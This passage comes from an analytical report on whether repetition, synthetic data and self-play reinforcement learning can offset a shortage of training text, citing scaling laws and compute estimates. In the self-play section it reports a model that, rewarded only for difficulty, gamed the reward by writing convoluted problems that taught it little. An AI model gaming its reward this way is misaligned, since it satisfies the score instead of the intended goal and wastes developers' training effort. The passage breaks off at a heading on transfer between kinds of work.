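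Hiding tokens can still help an ordinary model a little. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with some tokens hidden at random. In models already trained with strong weight decay on 200 to 400 million tokens, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. However, each training step required a second pass through the model. The largest improvement on a standard test was from 45% to 55% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%.

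### A ceiling that falls with scale

Qin and colleagues set out to measure how the saturation ceiling changes with the size of the model and the dataset. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma-3, an open collection of training text. They then added up to 120 billion tokens of derived data, meaning data that a developer makes from an existing corpus by repeating, rephrasing or distilling it. The experiments took more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Their law is

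L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

D is the amount of fresh data and D′ the amount of derived data. η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, from zero to one. It falls as the developer adds more derived data, following the same curve as in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The difference is that the ceiling is no longer constant:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, they estimated K at about 56,000, ρ at −0.42 and σ at −0.41. Because both exponents are negative, the ceiling falls as fresh tokens per parameter or model size increases. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, R* is 56,000 × 20^(−0.42) × (6 × 10⁸)^(−0.41), or about 4. Extra passes, however many, can therefore substitute for at most about four times the original amount of fresh data.

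| Parameters | Fresh tokens, at 20 per parameter | R* for repetition | R* for rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 | about 0 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.2 | about 0 |

Only the first two rows are within the range that Qin and colleagues tested. The last row extrapolates to a model more than 1,600 times larger than any they tested. If the 600-million-parameter value is held fixed and σ varies across its 95% interval, the value for a trillion parameters ranges from 0.07 to 0.3.

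A developer short of data has fewer than 20 fresh tokens per parameter, which raises the ceiling somewhat. With this higher ceiling, repetition alone could make up for a shortage of up to about 13-fold for a model with 600 million parameters, 3.5-fold for one with 7 billion and 1.2-fold for one with a trillion.

In the rephrasing experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model rewrote each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. Rephrasing worked better than repetition for very small models and much worse for larger ones. The same model did all the rewriting, so the result may partly reflect how little a large model can learn from a small one.

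Qin and colleagues left the compute for rewriting out of their totals because rewriting can happen separately from training. But generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.4 billion for the rewriting model, which is nearly as many as the 3.6 billion needed to train their largest model on that token. A forecaster who needs the full compute penalty would have to count both rewriting and training, although a developer can reuse the rewritten text for several models.

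Qin and colleagues' law divides training into three regimes. A run is compute-bound while more derived data would still lower the loss. It becomes data-bound when only fresh data or a larger model would help. It is model-bound when the model is too small to benefit from more data of any kind. The compute-bound regime shrinks as models grow, because larger models need less derived data to reach the point where more stops helping. They estimate that the usual advice to make about four passes over the data suits models with around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models should make fewer.

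### Does the ceiling really fall?

Chai and Xiong found that longer training made repetition more useful, whereas Qin and colleagues found that a higher ratio of fresh tokens to parameters made it less useful. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, and compared each run directly with runs on fresh data instead of inferring the value of repetition from a fitted law. In every setting, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with 20 or fewer total tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

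Chai and Xiong attribute this conflict to the fitted law. An effective-data formula can't give repeated tokens a value below zero, yet in about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the model was worse than after a single pass. Also, where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the value of a token. When they worked backwards from a fitted law on their own runs, the upward trend disappeared.

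The two studies' findings also differ on model size. In Qin and colleagues' fit, the effects of ρ and σ almost cancel when the dataset is fixed, so a larger model has about the same ceiling as a smaller one. The ceiling falls when the dataset grows. Chai and Xiong found that on a fixed dataset, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes barely changed. Part of the difference between the studies may come from tuning. Without stronger regularisation, larger models overfit a fixed dataset sooner, and Qin and colleagues adjusted weight decay while Chai and Xiong kept one recipe throughout.

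Even a law without an explicit effect of model size can make repetition less useful at very large scale. Suppose a developer has a quarter of the compute-optimal data, or five tokens per parameter, and makes four passes over it. In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest law, overfitting adds 0.014 to the loss at any model size. Seeing four times as many tokens lowers the loss by 0.063 at 8.7 billion parameters, 0.026 at 70 billion and 0.008 at a trillion. At a trillion parameters, four passes would therefore be worse than one. This is as far an extrapolation as Qin and colleagues' ceiling, but both suggest that repetition becomes less useful at very large scale.

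### Testing the formulas on a larger model

Muennighoff and colleagues compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one trained on fresh data and the other on four passes over the same data. The model trained on repeated data had a 0.5% higher loss. This result is a rough test of the laws that other groups fitted to much smaller models, and the table shows the difference each law predicts. The conversion for Chai and Xiong's law assumes four bytes per token.

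| Law | Largest model with repeated data in the fit | Predicted difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest version | 500 million parameters | 0.6% |
| Chai and Xiong | 361 million | 1.5% |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four-constant version | 500 million | 1.8% |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 2.2% |

All four laws overestimate the harm, three of them by a factor of three or more. Under Qin and colleagues' law, the repeated tokens in this comparison are worth 0.57 of a fresh token, but the measured loss implies about 0.75 to 0.9. Lovelace and colleagues fitted both versions of their law to the same runs, and the version that matched those runs better is less accurate here. The groups used different text and training settings, so these results don't rule out a falling ceiling. They do suggest that small experiments can make repetition look worse for large models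 than it is.

Qin and colleagues tested their law by fitting it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the results for models up to 20 times larger. The typical error in the loss was about 8%, many times the difference that four passes made at 8.7 billion parameters. A forecaster can trust the broad pattern, which every group found with ordinary training settings: the first few passes over the same data are nearly as useful as fresh data, but the benefit of repetition eventually reaches a limit. The numbers for frontier models are much less reliable. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 1,100 times the largest fresh dataset in Qin and colleagues' experiments and about 20,000 times the largest in Kim and colleagues'.

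### Repetition in a compute forecast

For data shortages of up to about fourfold, a compute penalty of a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 is reasonable at the scales researchers have tested. If compute grows fivefold a year, that penalty delays a milestone by less than three months. For larger shortages, the limit on how much repetition can help matters more than the efficiency lost in the early passes.

In the earlier stylised forecast, a developer with four times today's data faced a 7.2-fold shortage and could never reach the milestone by making the model larger. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for effective data, about nine passes over the data would close the gap with 24% more compute, delaying the milestone by less than two months. If instead the milestone needs a trillion-parameter model when data is plentiful, and Qin and colleagues' ceiling holds at that scale, repetition would cover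 only a small part of the shortage. Two passes and a far larger model could still close the gap, but would take roughly 20 times the compute and delay the milestone by about two years.

A forecaster should also avoid counting repetition twice. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens of usable public text already includes a multiplier of up to five for repeated training. That figure therefore includes most of the benefit of repetition, and a forecaster who starts from it shouldn't apply the low penalty for repetition again. If the largest models can get only 1.2 times the value of the original text, not five times, the effective stock is about a quarter as large. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would use it up about a year and a half sooner.

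Better training methods could again raise the limit on how much models gain from repeated data, as stronger weight decay and ensembles did in small experiments. A forecast that includes algorithmic progress may already count some of that improvement, but only if past progress came from methods that reduce the need for data as well as compute.

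## What is synthetic data worth?

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, researchers got better results by having a model rewrite a fixed collection of text than by repeating the original for as long as repetition helped. Part of this benefit comes from learning the same text more thoroughly, which extra compute makes possible. Another part may come from knowledge that the rewriting model picked up from other data, and a developer who has already used all the available data can't count on that second part.

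### Where new information could come from

A model can work out consequences of what it knows, but it can't report a fact that appeared neither in its training data nor in its prompt. The worth of synthetic text therefore depends on what went into making it. Developers use four main processes:

| Process | Where new information could come from | Does compute alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an existing document, for example as questions and answers | The document, plus anything the rewriter adds from its own training | Only new presentations of the same facts |
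| Generating text from a prompt, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic | The generator's training data | No, though the text may be easier to learn from |
| Distilling, or training on the output of a stronger model | The stronger model's training data | No, because somebody had to collect that data |
| Filtering a model's own outputs with a checker | The checker's verdicts | Yes, if the checker is automatic and reliable and the model sometimes succeeds |

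The information from a checker can be measured in bits. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, learning which one passed provides about ten bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. That is little per attempt, but the model didn't have it before. A program that tests code or checks proofs can supply such verdicts for as long as there are problems to solve. Trial-and-error training in scored tasks relies on the same kind of feedback. When the checker is a model that grades essays, its verdicts can be no better than the human judgements it learned from.

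The processes also overlap. Rephrasing a document with a model trained on far more text is partly distillation, which makes many of the experiments hard to interpret.

### Faster training on rewritten web text

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite C4, a noisy collection of web pages, in several styles. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text, which made training about three times faster. With 85 billion tokens of real text, adding rewrites raised the average score on eight general tests from 47.4% to 49.4%. Doubling the real text instead made no difference. The researchers attributed the gains to cleaner writing and to styles closer to those of the tests. The models trained on the mix were slightly worse at predicting ordinary C4 text.

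*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

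Textbook-style text that a model wrote from keywords did worse. Training only on this text gave a notably higher loss than training on web text, and at small scales the best share of it in the training data was often below 5%.

An even larger comparison comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), its researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. With BeyondWeb's rewritten text, a model needed only 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, a 7.7-fold speedup. Against Nemotron-Synth, an earlier collection of rewritten text, the speedup was 2.7-fold. BeyondWeb's source documents had been selected for quality from another collection, so some of the 7.7-fold speedup reflects better selection. Kang and colleagues' baseline was unfiltered web text, which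 is also easy to beat.

A speedup helps a developer who is short of compute, but it doesn't directly show whether synthetic data would improve the best model a developer can train after running out of text, because the runs being compared had plenty of text left. Kang and colleagues also estimated the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and parameters. The estimates were lower for mixtures with synthetic text than for web text alone, which would mean a better final result, but they are extrapolated from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

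Rephrasing can also make discarded text usable. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 21 billion tokens. Replacing half of their high-quality web text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the average test score from 11.8 to 13.0. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text, so rewriting the rest could enlarge the stock of usable text.

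*RePro* (2025) describes a stricter test of this idea. The comparison model trained on the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion for four passes, or 115.2 billion tokens in total, so that its compute matched the combined compute of rewriting and training. The model trained with rewritten text still did better in all five task categories.

### Rewriting a fixed corpus

The clearest test of whether compute can replace data would use a rewriter trained only on the corpus it rewrites. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of web text. For each size, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text, then used only 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting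 instructions.

Training on the original text alone began to raise the loss after about three passes. At every model size, adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run without them. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew from the equivalent of 3 passes to 24. The rewrites improved the final result from the same text, even though the rewriter had very little outside knowledge to contribute. Stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap, since it delayed overfitting in the earlier experiments on repetition. The benefit also depended on the skill tested. On question answering, training on the original text alone gave better results until the budget exceeded six passes.

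In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) reported larger gains with a method called SynPro. They gave each model a tenth of its compute-optimal data and used a generator to rewrite that text. They trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding text that was well written, faithful to the source and still useful for the pretrained model to learn from. The next table shows how much fresh text would have given the same average score on nine tests.

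| Model | Original text | Worth when repeated | Worth with SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion |

At the two larger sizes, the SynPro models did better than models trained on the same number of entirely fresh tokens, which more thorough learning of the original text can't easily explain. The generator began as a model pretrained on other data, and the models that scored its output were also a source of outside knowledge. Question-and-answer formats may also have helped with the tests. At 2 billion parameters, the SynPro model scored 47% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 42% for the model trained on fresh text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored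 54%, compared with 56%.

SynPro's gains also shrank relative to the original corpus, from about 43 times its size for the smallest model to 18 times for the largest. The gains from repetition fell too, from about 8 times to 5.5. Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a forecaster shouldn't apply the 43-fold figure to a frontier model.

Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised the worth of the smallest model's data from 13.8 billion tokens to 34.1 billion. In a separate check, 96% of the trained generator's reformatted outputs were faithful to their source, compared with 35% for the untrained one. Here the checker helped mostly by keeping the generator from making things up, rather than by supplying new facts.

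In BeyondWeb's test of a data limit, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% after training on 20 billion fresh tokens and 45.5% after two passes over half of them. Having a model continue the existing documents brought the score back to 46.2%, and BeyondWeb's method raised it to 50.4%. But repeating the data had lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so the model was hardly short of data. The researchers also acknowledged that the model writing the continuations had trained on much more than 20 billion tokens.

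The evidence is mixed on whether synthetic data still helps as models get larger. Qin and colleagues projected that rephrasing would stop helping at around 7 billion parameters. In response, Roberts and colleagues showed that rewrites improved a 22-billion-parameter model, but it had plenty of fresh text, so the result doesn't show that rewrites can replace missing text at that size. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that the benefit grew with model size, the opposite of the trend Qin and colleagues projected. With 200 million tokens of real text, synthetic data lowered the loss by at least 0.06 more for models with 1.5 billion parameters than for models with 300 million. Llama 3.1 8B generated that synthetic data, and it had been trained on vastly more text than the models in the experiment.

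### Who supplied the teacher's data?

The 22-billion-parameter run shows how distillation can make a model seem to need less data. The rewrites came from SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion parameters but was trained on 11 trillion tokens. With 32% rewrites, the larger model's average error on 16 kinds of text fell from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. About a third of that improvement came from just one of the 16, a collection of code in 100 programming languages. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code, and the web text in the experiment contained less. The rewrites made no difference on C4's ordinary English web pages.

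The student's developer needed less code because SmolLM2's developers had already collected it. Roberts and colleagues didn't count SmolLM2's training as part of the run, which is reasonable for a developer who can download the model. But a forecast of the first transformative model concerns the leading developer, which has no stronger model to learn from. It can use its own earlier models or combine several of them, but those models learned from data it already had. Distillation therefore helps other developers catch up more than it helps the leader advance.

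Still, rephrasing isn't only distillation. If it were, larger rewriters should produce better training data because they know more, but above a modest size they generally don't. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit above 1 billion parameters. Of the four rewriters compared in the BeyondWeb experiments, the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training text.

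Condensing text seems to explain some of the benefit of synthetic data. DatologyAI's researchers compared Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger model, with plain summaries of web pages written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Models trained with either scored about 47%, compared with 45.5% without synthetic text. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore have come from condensing information already on the web.

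### Model collapse

Training repeatedly on model-written text can make models worse, which Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse. Suppose a fact appears once in a million documents. A model that learned every frequency perfectly would have about a 37% chance of leaving the fact out of a million new documents. If it does, a model trained only on those documents can't recover the fact. After five such rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73%. Real models also make errors, which later models copy. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the end of this process as vanishing variability, with less and less information about the original data remaining.

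Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that model collapse depends on throwing the original data away. They trained a series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose with each round. When they added the output to everything collected before, the loss stayed level or fell. Making the replacement dataset larger slowed the rise but didn't stop it, so the benefit of keeping the original text didn't come only from having more text.

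They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. When each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When the data accumulates, the second round adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error.

Accumulating data can prevent model collapse without making up for a shortage of real data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a statistical result that an estimate made from a model's synthetic data typically has twice the variance of one made from the real data, because sampling from the model adds noise.

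Researchers still disagree about whether a small share of synthetic data can cause model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that it can. Kang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues in which 1% synthetic data was enough to harm a model with 124 million parameters. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term "model collapse", says that in an earlier analysis, keeping a minimum share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

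Kang and colleagues found both patterns in a single round of training. Mixing rephrased text with web text did no harm at the scales they tested, but mixing in generated textbooks often raised the loss, especially with small amounts of data. This fits the mechanism, because a rephrased document is based on something a person wrote, while a textbook generated from a few keywords reflects whatever text the generator is most likely to produce.

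Even rephrasing can make text less varied. When Niklaus and colleagues asked a Qwen 3 model to turn 10,000 documents into maths problems, 7,619 of the results began with the same word. SmolLM2 followed the instructions less reliably but wrote more varied text, and models trained on its output did better than those trained on Qwen 3's.

### The compute needed for one useful token

To estimate the cost of making synthetic data, Roberts and colleagues count two operations per parameter for each token the rewriter reads and two for each token it writes. If a checking model then reads both versions, and rewrites are as long as their sources, the cost of one useful token is

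(4 × N_r + 4 × N_c) / p

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, N_c is the number in the checker, and p is the share of the output that passes. Training a model with N parameters on one token takes 6 × N operations, or 420 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| How the developer makes the data | Operations per useful token | Relative to training on it |
|---|---|---|
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrites documents, all kept | 6.8 billion | 0.016 |
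| An 8-billion-parameter model rewrites and another checks, half kept | 128 billion | 0.3 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model rewrites documents, all kept | 280 billion | 0.67 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model solves short problems, 1 in 20 solutions kept | 2.8 trillion | 6.7 |
| The same, 1 in 1,000 kept | 140 trillion | 330 |

The last two rows assume that the problems are short enough to ignore the compute needed to read them, and that a simple program checks the answers using almost no compute.

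Even rephrasing takes a lot of compute compared with training a small model. By this formula, rewriting 85 billion tokens with Maini and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, as much as training their largest model on 300 billion tokens.

Counting operations also understates the chip time needed, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to make FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion rewritten tokens, in about 14,700 H100 chip-hours. Each chip generated 9,200 tokens a second, which works out to about 6% of its peak speed. If training runs at 40% of peak speed, rewriting takes about six times as much chip time as the operation count suggests. That raises the first row of the table from 1.6% of the training compute to about 10%.

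To calculate a compute penalty from these figures, the forecaster must also choose a value for the rewritten tokens. Suppose a developer has a quarter of the compute-optimal data and makes up the rest with rewrites. If each rewritten token is worth as much as a fresh one and the rewriting model is small, the penalty is barely above one. If each is worth half a fresh token and takes 30% as much compute to generate as to train on, the penalty is 2.2. With compute growing fivefold a year, that delays a milestone by about six months.

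The cost of rewriting is therefore unlikely to stop a developer. The larger uncertainty is how quickly rewrites lose value as a developer makes more of them from the same documents, which no published experiment has measured near frontier scale. But generating checked solutions to hard problems can be prohibitively expensive, because the model may have to make thousands of attempts for each success.

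### What developers disclose

Developers say that they use synthetic data but seldom say how much. According to *BeyondWeb*, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it, but the paper doesn't give the share of synthetic data for any of these models. DatologyAI used the BeyondWeb method to help prepare a 7-trillion-token dataset for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B, but didn't say how much of the dataset was synthetic.

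Open datasets give a better idea of the volume of synthetic data. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nvidia's Nemotron-CC includes two trillion rephrased tokens, and that several recent models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Two trillion tokens would be about 6% of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's training data, but these figures don't show what share of DeepSeek's data was synthetic.

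Developers may also train on synthetic text without meaning to, because newly collected web pages can contain it. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023.

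## Can trial-and-error training replace missing data on real work?

Trial and error can replace missing records of work when a program can score the result. The model produces its own practice data, so training mainly needs compute. This has worked well in mathematics and programming, where models now write many of their own practice tasks. Most other jobs first need a realistic setting and a reliable scorer, which take expert labour to build. How many jobs need their own tasks depends on how far skills carry over from one kind of work to another, and the evidence on that is mixed.

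### Why the web has so little of this data

Most web pages show the result of work, not the steps that led to it. A company publishes its annual accounts, but not the spreadsheets, messages and corrected mistakes behind them. An AI agent, a model that takes many actions in a row to reach a goal, has to learn those steps. Collecting more web pages wouldn't help much, because most of them would leave out the steps too. Forethought points out that even for AI research, there is plenty of code online but much less material that shows good judgement about what to research.

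Software is the main exception, because programmers leave detailed records of their work online, while accountants and nurses don't. Programmers who share code on the website GitHub often include a description of a problem, the change that fixed it, and tests that check the fix. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek searched millions of these records and turned them into tens of thousands of practice tasks. The tests are used to score each task, since they show whether a new fix works.

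Developers can pay people to create the missing records. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought. Forethought also calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. However, training on demonstrations mostly limits a system to the skill of the people giving them, while trial and error can take it further.

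### How a scored task turns compute into data

Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter. They explain that an RL environment consists of a setting, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the actions a model can take in it. A task adds an instruction, such as to summarise revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result.

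During training, the model attempts the same task many times, choosing its actions partly at random so that the attempts differ. The grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, because the training data are the model's own attempts, which take only compute to produce.

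Training on a single task can use a lot of compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected that within a year a typical task would take 64 attempts of about 500,000 tokens each, or 32 million tokens. Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for one task and 1.3 × 10²⁵ for a million. The latter is about a third more than the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needed for pretraining.

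However, the feedback is sparse. If the grader only passes or fails each attempt, the model gets at most 64 yes-or-no answers for those 32 million tokens. Cotra's horizon length reflects the same problem, since feedback requires more compute when a task takes longer to finish.

The attempts also have to differ in their scores. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, the scores don't show which actions to favour. For a task the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is p⁶⁴ + (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is 27% when the model succeeds 2% of the time and 94% when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one would discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%. As a model improves, its old tasks stop being useful, so the developer needs a steady supply of harder ones.

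### Models that write their own tasks

If models can write those harder tasks, compute can supply both the tasks and the attempts at them. A forecaster could then reasonably treat a shortage of agentic data as a larger compute requirement. Games are the best-known precedent. DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both wrote and solved short programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter checked the answers. The reward for writing a puzzle was one minus the model's success rate at solving it, but zero if the model always or never succeeded. This favoured puzzles that were hard but possible. The trained model scored an average of 1.8 points higher in maths and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples.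 The training raised scores more in larger models, by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on real software projects. The model broke a working program, wrote tests that exposed the fault, and then tried to repair it. This training raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. A second version, trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests, scored lower throughout training.

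Longer tasks are harder to invent because the starting screen doesn't show what is possible. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) had a model explore an environment, complete something and write an instruction for what it had done. The final state served as the answer key, which guaranteed that the task had a solution. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent trained this way completed 59.67% of test tasks, compared with 62.65% for one trained on human-written tasks. AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing their data. Agents trained on self-made tasks and then on human-written ones did better than agents trained only on human-written ones.

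Developers already do this on a large scale. DeepSeek's models wrote the instructions for nearly two thirds of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
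| Planning and other general tasks | 4,417 | Built by models | Written by models |

The general tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. In one, the agent has to plan a three-day trip that obeys a long list of rules about budgets and ratings. A program can check a finished plan quickly, but finding one takes a lot of searching. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

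More recent pipelines are larger. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that planted bugs in existing programs and produced about 800,000 checkable tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the improvements in the model's post-training to changes in how DeepSeek automatically produced data and environments, and to using more of them, rather than to a new algorithm.

Adding environments still seems to help. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a project with more than 45,000 software environments in which each doubling of the data added about the same number of points to scores on SWE-bench Verified. In *ToolSpace* (2026), using the full set of synthetic training data instead of half improved results on all five benchmarks. Exponential growth in human-made environments would soon become unaffordable, but models can make environments much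 more cheaply.

Models can also make tasks hard enough to challenge the best current systems. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an automatic method for adding requirements to existing tasks. On one benchmark, the added requirements cut the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 86.67% to 28.57%.

### Where self-play stalls

Short experiments can make self-play look more open-ended than it is. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds on about 3,300 mathematical statements, using the proof checker Lean as the scorer. When the model was rewarded only for the difficulty of the problems it wrote, it learned to write convoluted problems that taught it little. Eventually, more than 80% of them required proving that at least one of several statements was true.

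The researchers fixed this by having another copy of the model grade each new problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved ones. With this change, the estimated ceiling on the share of statements the model could prove was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the statements than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made millions of attempts by then, so the comparison doesn't show that it had become better at mathematics than the larger one.

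Others have also found early plateaus. In *Tool-R0* (2026), smaller models' accuracy at using software tools typically peaked around the third round, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five. *SWE-growth* (2026) warns that a valid repair task may teach the current model nothing. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play keeps working only if each round gives the model more to learn, and they suggest adding new material from outside.

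Wei and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why training needs outside material. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn everything about Python, but wouldn't learn what real software projects contain. Their results support this. When they simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line changes. The best training came from a mix of deleting code and undoing programmers' past changes, so it used the human history of each project.

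All these experiments depended on something people had already built, such as a programming language, a proof checker, a set of theorems or a simulated phone. As with synthetic text, compute can't supply facts that neither the environment nor the model contains. A model could write a simulation of a hospital ward, for example, but its errors about how patients behave would carry over into the simulation, and training there would reinforce them.

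### More compute on the same tasks

If the supply of tasks is fixed, extra compute eventually stops helping. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this with about 53,000 maths problems, which their models practised on repeatedly. They set aside 1,000 of the problems for testing and fitted a curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

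R is the share of test problems solved after C units of compute, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the highest share that training can reach. C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain (A − R₀), and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the paper's best method in one set of comparisons. With that value, three times C_mid yields 90% of the possible gain and ten times yields 99%. Any further compute can add only the remaining 1%.

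The curve predicts well within one training setup. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results at 100,000. But factors other than data also affect the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model needed only a sixth of the compute to overtake the smaller one. The study didn't vary the number of distinct problems, so it doesn't show how much adding problems would have raised the ceiling.

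Tasks seem to stay useful through more repetitions than text does. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a 2025 study of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which using the same maths tasks up to about 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. With ordinary text, the benefit starts to fall after about four passes. This is probably because a model writes a different attempt each time it repeats a task, whereas a repeated document is always the same. However, a task stops being useful once the model can solve it reliably. Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, so the set of useful problems shrank as the model improved.

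Forecasters have less evidence for these curves than for the scaling laws of pretraining. Epoch AI calls the data on reinforcement learning thin and thinks developers have probably made the training much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the early part of a run predicted the rest better for some mixes of training tasks and some tested skills than for others.

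### Does the training carry over to other work?

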